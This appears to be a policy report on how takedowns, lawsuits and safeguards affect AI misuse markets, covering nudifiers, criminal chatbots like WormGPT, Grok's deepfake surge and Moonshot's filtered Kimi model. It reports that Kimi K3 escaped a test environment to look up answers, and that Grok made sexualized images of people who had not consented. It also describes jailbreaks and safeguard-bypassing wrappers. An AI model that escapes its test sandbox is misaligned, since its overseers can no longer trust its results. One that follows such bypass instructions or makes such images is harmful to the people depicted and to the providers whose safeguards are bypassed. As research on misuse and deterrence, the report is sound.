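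A British household could replace its pirate sites with Netflix for £6.99 a month, but no lawful service makes fake nudes of people the user knows, so the increase in paid viewing has no equivalent for nudifiers. Without a lawful substitute, users could search harder for another nudifier. But anyone who gives up stops doing harm, whereas someone who simply stops watching pirated films brings film studios no revenue. Fraudsters have a partial lawful substitute, because an ordinary chatbot can do some of what they need, such as correcting the grammar of an email that seems harmless.

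Even with Netflix available, the 2014 block turned few pirates into customers. Danaher and colleagues estimate that it raised an affected non-subscriber's chance of subscribing by only 1.1–1.5 percentage points. Their evidence on search is more relevant to AI tools. They describe a randomised experiment in which moving pirate links lower in search results increased legal viewing, and a study in which book sales rose by 15% after a company had pirated copies removed from websites and search results. Since many people reach nudifiers through search engines, demoting or removing these sites in search results could affect many of their customers even if no site closed.

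### Online drug markets

Silk Road, which opened in February 2011, was the first successful anonymous online drug market. It ran on Tor, a network that hides the location of both websites and their visitors, and customers paid in bitcoin. The FBI closed it in October 2013 and arrested its operator.

For *Measuring the Longitudinal Evolution of the Online Anonymous Marketplace Ecosystem* (2015), Soska and Christin repeatedly copied the pages of 35 such markets and analysed 16. They estimated sales from customer reviews, which many of the markets required after each order. The reviews did not show how many units a customer bought, so they counted each review as one unit, which makes their totals minimum estimates.

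Silk Road was selling about $300,000 of goods a day in 2013. After it closed, two smaller markets quickly took over much of the trade, but both soon shut, and the operators of one apparently stole their customers' money. Former Silk Road staff and sellers opened Silk Road 2.0 about a month after the original closed. By late January 2014, total sales were far higher than before the closure. In November 2014, American and European police seized Silk Road 2.0 and several smaller markets. Within weeks, total sales had recovered to more than half their previous level, as customers moved to two large markets that the police had not closed.

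Bhaskar, Linacre and Machin (2017), in *The Economic Functioning of Online Drugs Markets*, found an even stronger recovery. The number of drugs on offer rose from about 14,000 before Silk Road closed to about 32,000 in April 2014. They also studied the closures of Silk Road 2.0 and of Evolution, whose operators disappeared in 2015 with a reported $12 million. Three months after each of the three closures, the whole market was at least as large as before.

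The number of drugs on offer can exaggerate growth. On Evolution, average daily sales per item fell from $85 to $19 between July and September 2014 as new sellers arrived. But the recovery was real, because Soska and Christin's sales estimates also show that the trade outgrew Silk Road within four months of its closure. Bhaskar and colleagues suspect that many people first learned from news of the closure that they could buy drugs online. This is hard to test, because the trade was already growing very fast and there was no unaffected market to compare it with. It might have grown even more had Silk Road stayed open.

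The closures changed what people bought for two or three months. Cannabis usually made up about a quarter of sales, but its share rose to as much as half after seizures and large frauds, perhaps because it carries lighter penalties than other drugs.

### How ratings kept quality up

Customers had good reason to return because they mostly got what they had paid for. Adverse selection was far weaker than Akerlof's model would suggest. Bhaskar and colleagues examined more than 1.5 million rated drug sales and found that only 1–3% had a negative rating. About 60% of the complaints in the accompanying comments were about delivery, 29% about fraud and only 7% about the quality of the drugs.

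Sellers who received negative ratings on 10% of their sales in one month sold about 20% less the next month. Sellers with poor records were also more likely to leave the market. The threat of losing future customers thus gave sellers some of the incentive to deal honestly that courts and refunds provide in lawful trade. Most markets also offered escrow, in which the market holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive.

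Bhaskar and colleagues compared these ratings with purchases by undercover police on American streets. The police were cheated in 8.2% of heroin purchases and 7.2% of cocaine purchases. Online, 0.9–3.2% of heroin sales and 1.4–3.8% of cocaine sales received negative ratings, depending on the market. The measures differ because the police tested the drugs they bought. Most online customers could not, and they may not notice a dangerous additive. But most online complaints had nothing to do with quality, so the gap between street and online sales is probably real.

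Escrow protected buyers from sellers but not from the market's operators. In February 2014, thieves took about $2.6 million in bitcoin from Silk Road 2.0. Its sales fell steeply until April, while its competitors kept their customers. Fraud damaged the market where it happened without shrinking the trade as a whole.

Similar ratings could make anonymous sellers of criminal AI tools fairly reliable, particularly since a buyer can test within an hour whether a chatbot will write a scam email. Sellers who work alone through private messages have no such ratings, so they are more likely to cheat.

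### Attack-for-hire sites

A booter is a website that charges a fee to knock other websites or home internet connections offline. It floods the target with traffic, often from many machines at once, in a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack. Operators often describe their sites as tools for testing a customer's own network. An attack costs a few dollars and takes no technical skill, and many customers are teenagers who want to throw an opponent out of an online game. Booters are probably the best precedent for nudifiers, because both sell a cheap, immediate way to harm someone to people who could not do it alone.

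*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compared five years of attack records with the dates of police operations and court cases. Widely reported court cases had no consistent effect, and closing a single booter (an attack-for-hire site) reduced attacks only briefly. Larger disruptions reduced attacks for longer. In 2016 Hack Forums, a discussion site where many booters found customers, closed its section for them, and attacks around the world stayed lower for 13 weeks. In December 2018 the FBI seized a group of booter sites and charged some of their operators, and attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks.

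Advertising aimed at customers also seemed to help. For about six months from December 2017, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements telling young people who looked for booters that using them was a crime. Attacks on British targets stopped increasing, while attacks on American targets continued to rise. With only two countries in the comparison, something else could explain the difference, but the campaign was cheap and did not require finding the operators.

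In December 2022 US authorities seized about four dozen web addresses used by booter (attack-for-hire) services. According to Krebs on Security, prosecutors said that one of the services, IPStresser, had more than two million registered users and had carried out 30 million attacks. Police in several countries later set up fake booter sites to catch or scare customers. In May 2023 US authorities seized 13 more addresses, most of which belonged to services that had returned after the earlier seizures.

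*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) measured the effects of the seizures using web traffic, several sets of attack records and conversations among booter users. More than half of the sites seized in December 2022 came back, typically within a day. The returning sites had 80–90% fewer visitors, and the number of attacks worldwide fell by 20–40%, though the fall in attacks lasted only about six weeks. All of the sites seized in May 2023 returned, typically within two days, and the operation had little effect on attacks.

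Attacks recovered even though the returning sites remained unpopular, probably because customers moved to booters that the police had missed, although a few heavy users could also account for many attacks. Judging by the conversations, the seizures also seem to have made users more worried about getting caught and led some operators to leave the business.

In *Taking Down Booters* (2025), a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, the blog of Cambridge University's security researchers, Vu and colleagues argue that the police should aim to keep the market unstable. They would count it as a success if booters stopped being an easy toy for teenagers and became a specialist service for committed criminals. This is a reasonable aim for nudifiers too, since much of the harm in schools comes from people who would not go to great trouble to use them, but it would do less for victims of organised blackmail.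 The approach has the same limit with booters, since skilled attackers may also use them, according to Europol (The Hacker News, 2026).

The attack-for-hire trade was still large enough in April 2026 for police in 21 countries to take down another 53 web addresses. They arrested four people, identified more than 75,000 users and sent warnings to users, according to ThreatCluster's *Global Crackdown on DDoS-for-Hire Services*. The operation reached far more customers through warnings than operators through arrests. Police could send similar warnings to a nudifier's customers if they could seize its customer list.

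### The 2018 US law on sex advertising

Most of these operations used existing criminal or copyright law, but in March 2018 the US Congress passed a new law, FOSTA. An earlier law had protected websites from most lawsuits over what their users posted. FOSTA removed that protection for certain sex trafficking cases and made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote prostitution.

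Within days of the vote, the classified-advertising site Craigslist closed its entire American personals section, including the sections for friendship and romance. It said it could not take the risk without endangering its other services. DuPont had stopped supplying implant makers for much the same reason.

The FBI seized Backpage, the largest American site for sex advertising, in April 2018, five days before the president signed FOSTA. Prosecutors relied on older laws against promoting prostitution and laundering money. Later changes in the market therefore reflect both the seizure and the new law, and their effects are difficult to separate.

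In June 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that the online commercial sex trade had spread across many sites and that some operators had moved their platforms abroad. Police found it harder to gather tips and evidence. Backpage had generally answered legal requests for information, while getting information from foreign sites often required a slow request to another government. Federal prosecutors had used FOSTA's criminal offence only once by then, partly because they were already succeeding with older laws.

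Police can lose evidence in AI cases too. A company such as xAI keeps records of its users and can be ordered by an American court to hand them over, so police can sometimes identify a person who made an illegal image. If that person switches to an offshore nudifier or a downloaded model, the next offence may be more likely to go unpunished. In the net-harm test, this would raise r, the harm that each person does after switching, if offenders who escape punishment go on to make more images.

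### When a closure lasted

No closure in these studies ended a trade, and the measurable effects lasted weeks or months. They lasted longest when the authorities seized something slow to replace, such as Megaupload's huge collection of files or the web addresses that booters' customers already knew. A nudifier's operator can replace its model for free, so its customers, search ranking and payment accounts are probably the slowest to rebuild.

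The number of sites mattered because it determined whether users still knew of an alternative. For nudifiers, counting websites can mislead because one operator often runs several. Closing all the sites of a few large operators could leave more users without a known alternative than closing the same number of unrelated sites. But if the police closed one well-known site and left the operator's others online, the operator might redirect its customers to them.

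Continuing pressure also worked better than a single operation. British blocks stayed in force, and by April 2015 the courts had extended them to more than 125 sites. A domain seizure loses much of its effect once the operator registers a new address and customers find it. Danaher and colleagues cite a similar pattern in Sweden, where a law that made it easier to pursue individual pirates raised music sales by 36% for six months. Sales then returned to normal as enforcement slackened.

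## How commercial AI providers respond to legal pressure

Companies such as OpenAI, Google and xAI are easy to find and have a lot to lose, so they often change a product before a court orders them to, whereas the operators of pirate sites and booters hid from the law and usually reacted only after a seizure. These early changes make the law's effect hard to isolate, because bad publicity, a business partner or the company's own policy could also have caused them.

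### Legal exposure in December 2026

Most American injury suits against AI companies concern harm to the person using the product. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her teenage son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims go forward, including the claim that the app was a badly designed product, and the two sides agreed to settle in January 2026. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI over their son's suicide in August 2025. Garcia's case suggests that courts will treat a chatbot as a product for some purposes, but the court did not decide whether the maker is liable when a user harms somebody else.

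Two later suits come closer to that question. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced the delusions of the son who killed her. In January 2026 the writer Ashley St. Clair sued xAI over sexualized images of her that X users had made with Grok. Her case is more relevant to misuse-capable tools because Grok itself generated the images at a stranger's request.

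On 12 November 2026, four advocacy groups asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on documented cyberattacks and on the companies' own warnings that AI might destroy humanity. A press release from one plaintiff, Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), accuses the companies' systems of spreading bioweapons and cyberattacks, so harm by users is part of the argument. The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court forbid unlawful business practices. As of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze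 Frontier AI* (2026). A victory for the plaintiffs would amount to a prohibition on the companies' new models, whether or not anyone had misused them.

State laws on frontier AI, meaning the most powerful models, require far less. California's, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety plan, follow it, and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws are about catastrophes, which California defines as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. California's law could therefore apply when a user gets expert help with a biological weapon, but not when a user makes a fake nude. Neither law lets victims sue for damages.

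The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defect, without proof of negligence. Another person's contribution to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. A victim of misuse might therefore argue that a missing safeguard was a defect, though no court has yet ruled on that. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so someone who lost their savings to an AI-written scam would have no claim under it. A woman diagnosed with an illness after a deepfake attack might have one. The directive exempts free software supplied outside a business, which protects most hobbyists who share uncensored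 models.

| Source of pressure | Status in early December 2026 | Harm done by users |
|---|---|---|
| US injury suits | Garcia's case settled, others filed since | Central to St. Clair's case, absent from most |
| Virginia and Oregon suits over Grok | Filed in November, undecided | Covered through claims about weak or misdescribed safeguards |
| Suit to halt frontier AI | Filed 12 November | Part of the argument, but the plaintiffs seek a halt |
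| California frontier law | In force | Only in catastrophes, such as help with weapons |
| New York RAISE Act | Due on 1 January 2027 | Similar to California |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies to products marketed after 9 December | Possible if a weak safeguard counts as a defect |

For ordinary fraud and fake nudes, companies face more risk from general consumer law, regulators and individual lawsuits than from the new laws on frontier AI. But California's frontier AI law affects misuse indirectly, because a company can be fined for dropping safeguards it promised in its published plan, which makes a voluntary policy partly binding.

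### What happened to Grok

xAI had chosen to allow sexual material. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, describe it as fairly unusual among the leading developers of closed models in deliberately letting its video generator produce such content. The news outlet 404 Media had also reported in 2025 that Grok would undress women in public replies on X, so the problem was known before the surge that began in late December. On 8 January 2026 the chatbot made 7,751 sexualized images in a single hour, by one researcher's count. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites an estimate from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok generated at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images.

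X at first blamed users. In an early January statement, quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), it threatened consequences for people who prompted Grok to make illegal content. The statement did not change the tool. Jaruszewski's *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* (2026) reports that Grok was still sexualizing famous women and minors on 7 January.

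Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did the same the next day. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation that could lead to a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of X's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. California's attorney general and the European Commission opened investigations later that month.

The paywall of 9 January followed warnings from British ministers but came before Ofcom's formal investigation. On 14 January, X announced limits on editing photographs of real people. It added that in countries where images of real people in bikinis or underwear are illegal, it would block all users on X from making them. This rule is the clearest sign that the law influenced X, because a company worried only about its reputation would have had little reason to treat countries differently.

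Tests after the announcement showed that the changes were incomplete. Nine Reuters reporters gave the Grok chatbot clothed photographs of themselves and their colleagues and asked for sexualized versions, telling it that the person had not consented. It complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) between 14 and 16 January and 29 of 43 (67%) on 27 and 28 January, but with so few requests the drop could be due to chance. Rival chatbots refused the same requests. The Grok account on X was by then producing such images at a much lower rate than before. So xAI had mostly fixed the public feature, which drew the complaints, and left much of the private chatbot unchanged. Fontana and colleagues' finding of sexualized images in February and March is consistent with this.

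Nobody can say how much of the change was due to the law, because ministers, regulators, the press and Apple, which had reportedly threatened to remove Grok from its store, all put pressure on xAI at around the same time. No regulator had yet fined the company, so any legal effect came from the threat of future penalties. The formal process has been much slower. Ofcom was still issuing updates on its investigation in October (Ofcom, 2026), and in December Vergnolle was still treating the Commission's investigation as a test of whether the EU will enforce its existing platform law. If the formal process ends without a serious penalty, the next company in xAI's position may take such threats less seriously.

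### Filters on hosted and downloadable models

Some companies added safeguards before anyone sued them, and their experience helps show what safeguards can do apart from the law. When OpenAI launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022, it kept the model on its own servers. It removed sexual images from the training data, blocked explicit requests and the names of celebrities, checked the generated images and suspended suspicious users. Researchers later got the model to produce some sexual content, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it to make fake nudes of particular people on a large scale.

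Stability AI released Stable Diffusion four months later with a licence, a user agreement and a filter for sexual images, but users could download the model and switch the filter off. The company had trained the model on web images that included pornography, and altered versions became the main tools for making sexual deepfakes.

### Leaving material out of training

A developer can make a published model harder to misuse by removing dangerous material from its training data. The user must then teach the model the missing skill, which takes data, computing power and some knowledge. Stability AI tried this with Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, filtering out adult images. It seems to have returned to less filtered data with the next major version, SDXL, in July 2023. Kamachee and colleagues compared three generations of Stable Diffusion on the model-sharing site Civitai by counting altered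 versions tagged for sexual content. Their published ratios also allow a rough estimate of the number of altered versions without the tag.

| Version | Adult images in training | Sexual altered versions | Other altered versions (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | Included | 37,075 | 76,000 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | Filtered out | 186 | 930 |
| SDXL | Apparently included | 19,015 | 28,000 |

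The fall from 37,075 to 186 overstates the filter's effect. Non-sexual versions also fell by almost 99%, so hobbyists largely ignored Stable Diffusion 2 for all purposes. If sexual versions had fallen at the same rate as the others, there would have been about 460, and the actual number was about 60% lower. The filter may have caused some of the general unpopularity, since some users complained that the model was too heavily censored. Others disliked how it handled artists and celebrities, and Kamachee and colleagues also mention changes in the model's design as a possible cause.

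The bigger problem with treating Stable Diffusion 2 as a success is that anyone who wanted sexual images could keep using the older version, and many did. The filter reduced misuse of one model, but nobody measured whether it reduced the number of fake nudes. It might have done so if the company had filtered its first release, before a free alternative existed. Users also complained about the filter, and the company apparently gave in to this commercial pressure.

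Filtering training data can fail when the developer does it badly, or possibly when the model is too capable for filtering to matter. Alibaba reported that it had filtered inappropriate content from the training data of its video model, Wan 2.1. Yet the Wan family accounted for 94% of the sexual videos that Kamachee and colleagues found on Civitai when they searched by model. Alibaba gave no further details and did not answer their questions, so they could not judge its method. They also examined the reports of ten popular open-weight video models and found hardly any description of measures against sexual deepfakes. A court that asks whether safeguards were "reasonable", as Arkansas's law requires, will therefore have little industry practice to compare them with.

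### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot applied the same idea to hacking in October 2026. British and American government evaluators had tested its earlier open-weight model, Kimi K3, on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. According to NIST, the US standards agency, K3 got to step 17 on average, while the best American models got to 28.5. But K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break into a computer.

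The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests a reason for K3's weakness. A White House adviser had accused Moonshot of training it on answers from an Anthropic model whose filters block advanced hacking requests. If so, K3 would have had few hacking answers to learn from, and Anthropic's safeguards would have lowered the quality of a rival's free model, though any such protection did not last long.

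K3.1 Pro is K3 with far more computing power spent on the last stages of training. As that training increased, the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the skill to security-related text in its general training data and to security exercises in later training, where the model is rewarded for completing tasks. The company removed both from the training of the version it would publish and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

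Moonshot then compared this filtered version with one it had trained without the removal. Each had to write working exploits for recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel. Each model received the program's source code and a short hint, and passed if it could run code of its choice on the target within three attempts. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the filtered one 81%. K3 had solved 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

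The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the new training still added almost 48 points to K3's score, compared with the 57 it would have added without the removal, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement. The difference might be larger on harder tasks, because the 90.5% score without the removal is already close to the test's maximum.

The removal has an even smaller effect on what attackers can get. DeepSeek's rival open model, V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test. If Moonshot had published the unfiltered version, the best score among these free models would have been 90.5% instead. Someone who wanted the strongest free hacking tool on this measure would have picked DeepSeek's. A rule that applied to every open-weight developer would not have this weakness, but it would need to bind companies in several countries.

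Moonshot says it does not want its open models to extend the frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This is less reassuring than it sounds because the closed models still have their providers' safeguards. The delay may still help people who fix software. Import AI (2026) quotes a finding by the British government's AI Security Institute that recent open models match the hacking skills of closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

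A new law is unlikely to have prompted Moonshot to curb its new model's hacking ability. China had proposed export controls only the week before, and the draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools for finding flaws, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The draft was still open for public comment. Retraining a model of this size would probably have taken longer than a week, though the company could have expected the controls. Political pressure and concern for its reputation are at least as plausible as causes. In July the White House had accused Moonshot of using banned American chips, and in August K3 was criticized for escaping a test environment to look up the answers online. The change seems best described as company policy made with future law in mind.

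### Checked users, closed features and closed countries

A hosted provider can limit a capability to selected customers. In February 2026 OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that lets security professionals verify their identity and use its models for work that its filters might otherwise block. Hay and Spier's model of harmful buyers would support this approach, because it separates those buyers from lawful customers. The programme's weakness is that a stolen or borrowed account looks the same as one used by its verified owner.

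Other companies have withdrawn a feature or left a country. Character.AI stopped open-ended conversations for users under 18 in November 2025, after Garcia and other families had sued. Civitai blocked British visitors in July 2025 because of the cost of complying with the UK's Online Safety Act. The law clearly affected the company's decision, but it probably had only a modest effect on the supply of altered models, because British users could get round the block with a VPN, like customers of blocked pirate sites, and Civitai remained open everywhere else. Ofcom has kept up the pressure on firms that stay, warning them in September 2026 that they had only weeks left to put measures in place against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes (Ofcom, 2026).

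Civitai's earlier ban on models of real people came in large part because a card processor cut the site off, though new regulations also contributed. Payment pressure and legal pressure are hard to separate, because a processor may be worried about its own legal exposure or only about its brand. Users moved banned files to Hugging Face, where they also broke the published rules, but some stayed available for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. The pressure each site felt to enforce its rules mattered more than the rules themselves.

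### Suing people who steal access

Providers can also use the law against those who misuse their products. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia, and the case became public the next month. Microsoft alleged that they had stolen customers' access keys for its Azure OpenAI Service, built software to bypass its safeguards and sold access to others, who used it to make sexual images of celebrities, among other things. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website at the centre of the operation. In February 2025 the company named four of the defendants, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

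Microsoft reported that the case caused alarm in the group. Members speculated about who had been identified, some posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers, and a few wrote to the lawyers to blame others. These are signs of deterrence like those Vu and colleagues saw among booter users after seizures. But Microsoft gave no count of harmful images before and after, so the effect on supply is unknown. Its hacking, copyright and racketeering claims did not depend on a new AI statute. A company can bring such claims only if the seller relied on the company's servers, so they would not work against someone who runs a downloaded model.

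### Costs to lawful users

Safeguards that take abilities away from attackers also take some of them away from security researchers, who often have to write an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious. A defender who used K3.1 Pro on tasks like those in Moonshot's test would fail twice as often as with the unfiltered version. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations check old software that rarely gets a security review. An attacker can switch to DeepSeek's model or a stolen account, while a hospital or a bank may be allowed to use only approved tools. A safeguard that lowers the skill of both sides equally could therefore leave defenders worse off.

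Ordinary programmers seem to have lost little from the filtering. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. On Moonshot's own benchmark of long coding tasks, it scored 61.2%, against 55.95% for K3, according to Maier. The published comparison of the filtered and unfiltered versions covers only hacking, so a small loss in general coding is still possible.

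Identity checks burden people who are hard to verify. An employee of a known security firm can prove a professional need in minutes. A student, a hobbyist who reports flaws for free, or a researcher in a country the provider does not serve may not be able to. They can use an open-weight model instead, so strict checks on hosted models may push some honest researchers towards the same tools attackers use.

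Sexual content raises a harder problem because, as Kamachee and colleagues point out, a model needs the same or very similar abilities to make consensual sexual images and abusive ones. Filtering training data to remove those abilities therefore affects artists who make adult content as well as abusers. Civitai's ban on models of real people also stops people from sharing models of their own faces. Some of these losses may be worth accepting, given what the victims of fake nudes suffer, but companies have no reason to consider them when they risk a lawsuit or the loss of their card processor only for allowing too much.

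Small developers can't afford some safety measures that large ones can. A company that releases a model in stages, monitoring its use before allowing downloads, can notice misuse and address it. Kamachee and colleagues recommend staged release but accept that it may be more onerous for academics and small firms, who often lack the servers and staff to host a model first. If a court treated staged release as part of reasonable care, a university laboratory might find it safer not to publish its model at all, while a company like Alibaba could comply easily.

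## Underground sale of AI tools for cybercrime

When lawful AI companies refuse to help with a crime, people can try to buy the same help elsewhere. Since 2023, sellers on hacking forums and the messaging app Telegram have advertised criminal chatbots with names such as WormGPT and FraudGPT, promising malware and scam emails without refusals. Researchers who bought the chatbots, or read what customers wrote about them, found that the market was small and depended heavily on the lawful companies' own models, although the advertisements made the chatbots look like a ready replacement for what those companies refuse to provide.

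### The market in 2023

Lin, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Malla*, made the first systematic measurement. They searched nine underground markets and forums for 145 terms related to language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and collected 13,353 listings dated between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and 12 October 2023. Only 25 of the listings advertised criminal chatbots or similar services, and these came down to 14 services. A later search had a similar yield. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 32 listings about uncensored models among 16,106 from three forums. About 62% of the 32 advertised finished applications, while in the others people explained how to build one at home. (Both searches began from AI keywords, so neither shows how large a part AI plays in underground trade as a whole.)

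Prices ranged from $0.78 for 50 messages with DarkGPT to $199 a month for BLACKHATGPT. WormGPT, the best-known brand, cost €109 a month. Lin and colleagues found two of its cryptocurrency addresses, which received 84 payments worth $28,325 between 20 July and 12 September 2023. A decade earlier, the online drug market Silk Road had sold about ten times as much in a single day. WormGPT may have had other addresses, but it was still a very small business for the press it received.

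Lin and colleagues also tried to buy the services and got nine, seven by paying and two as free samples. The sellers of WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT took their money and sent nothing, so three of ten paid orders failed. The seller of DarkBERT grew suspicious of their questions and refused to deal with them. By comparison, only 1–3% of rated sales on the anonymous drug markets had a negative rating. Ten orders are too few to estimate the fraud rate reliably, but the gap is large, and other forum users complained about the same sellers.

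### Price and quality

Adverse selection should be severe in such a market, and a weak link between price and quality would be one sign of it. Lin and colleagues gave each of the nine services 31 requests for malicious code, phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) and phishing websites, and repeated each request three times. The table covers the seven services whose underlying model they could identify. Each percentage is a share of a service's answers to that kind of request.

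| Service | Price in 2023 | Underlying model | Code that compiled | Readable phishing emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | OpenAI Davinci-003 | 65% | 87% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | OpenAI Davinci-003 | 57% | 93% |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | Uncensored version of Llama 2 | 21% | 87% |
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | OpenAI GPT-3.5 | 67% | 50% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | OpenAI GPT-3.5 | 5% | 0% |
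| BadGPT | $120 a month | OpenAI GPT-3.5 | 22% | 13% |
| WolfGPT | $150 | OpenAI Davinci-002 | 52% | 100% |

Lin and colleagues found no clear link between price and quality. BadGPT cost $120 a month and mostly failed, while Evil-GPT cost $10 and mostly worked. The three sellers who delivered nothing charged three of the four highest monthly prices. The underlying model's safeguards seem to explain quality better than price does. The two Davinci models were older and had few safeguards, whereas OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 to refuse harmful requests. All three services built on Davinci did fairly well on both tasks, but only one of the three built on GPT-3.5 did.

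Bad products had not driven out the good ones, although they would in Akerlof's model. Four services, Evil-GPT, WolfGPT, FreedomGPT and DarkGPT, kept getting favourable reviews. Customers could also test DarkGPT cheaply, since 50 messages cost 78 cents, but someone who pays $199 in advance for a month of a service has no such protection. The reviews were also incomplete, because customers reported frauds on separate discussion pages and not under the listings.

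Even the services that worked were not very good. Lin and colleagues asked them for exploits against two known flaws in call-centre software. Of the 50 programs they received, 22 compiled and none succeeded. The researchers also showed a mixture of genuine and phishing emails to 83 American adults, who recognised 78% of the chatbots' phishing emails and 69% of older ones that people had written without AI. The test left out sender addresses, which often reveal a scam, so it compared only the text. On that basis, a scammer in 2023 would have deceived more people by reusing an old email than by paying for a chatbot to write one.

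### Underground services on lawful models

Six of the seven services in the table ran on OpenAI's models. Among free tools, Lin and colleagues found 198 chatbots for malicious uses on Poe and FlowGPT, two lawful sites where people can publish customised versions of existing chatbots. Of these, 196 used a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. The models' safeguards still had some effect. When the researchers asked these free chatbots for phishing websites, about half of the answers were refusals on ethical grounds.

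Much of the underground supply therefore depended on lawful companies' products, and a decision by one of those companies could end it. On 4 January 2024 OpenAI retired its Davinci models, and WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped working. OpenAI was replacing old products, and there is no sign that it was targeting these sellers. By March 2024 only four of the nine services that Lin and colleagues had obtained were still running. Yet 24 of the 25 original listings were still up, so counting advertisements would have shown almost no change.

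The lawful host sites were slower to act. In the autumn of 2023, Lin and colleagues told Poe and FlowGPT what they had found. The following March, 87 of Poe's 125 malicious chatbots and 63 of FlowGPT's 73 were still available.

WormGPT's sellers announced its closure and blamed media attention, but other products still use the name. *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), by the security vendor Rapid7, reports that current versions of WormGPT share no code with the original. Many are wrappers around commercial models such as Grok or Mixtral, with instructions meant to get past the safeguards. Rapid7 describes most of the smaller brands as short-lived rebrandings or scams. It calls FraudGPT a staple of the underground economy, but Lin and colleagues paid for it and got nothing. Security vendors benefit when criminal AI looks dangerous, so Rapid7's dismissals of these products are more credible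 than its claim about FraudGPT.

### What forum users wrote

The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre keeps an archive of more than 100 million posts from hacking forums and chat channels, spanning more than 15 years. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) used it in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* to study customers instead of sellers. They searched for terms such as "LLM", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (making software by describing it to an AI) and kept 97,895 discussion threads that began between November 2022 and 10 December 2025.

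The researchers could not read every thread, so they selected about 3,200. They took 300 at random, 300 spread across topics that their software had identified, and 2,603 that a language model had flagged as relevant to AI-assisted coding or hacking. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions. The random threads were essential because the language model picked long, technical conversations, which on their own would have made AI-assisted hacking look far more common than it was.

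Criminal chatbots attracted much interest in 2023, but discussion of them has declined since early 2024. Most of the posts asked for free access or speculated about the future of hacking. Many reviewers found the tools of little use, and Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners used them to learn or to build something that worked. People who said they had developed one well-known chatbot wrote in 2024 that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". It ran on a free, downloadable model, so a patient customer could get most of what the sellers offered without paying.

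Users turned instead to jailbreaks, which are methods of getting mainstream chatbots to ignore their safeguards. These worked well at first, but from late 2024 people complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually lasted only a few days to a week. Many thought the Chinese company DeepSeek had weaker safeguards than its American rivals. Others moved to models they could run on their own computers, where a jailbreak keeps working because the model never changes, but they found these models slower and much less capable.

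Discussion of criminal chatbots stayed low after mainstream chatbots became harder to misuse. This is some of the best available evidence on displacement among cybercriminals, and it suggests that tighter safeguards did not simply send customers to underground sellers. Some users turned to downloaded models, some kept searching for new workarounds, and some may have given up.

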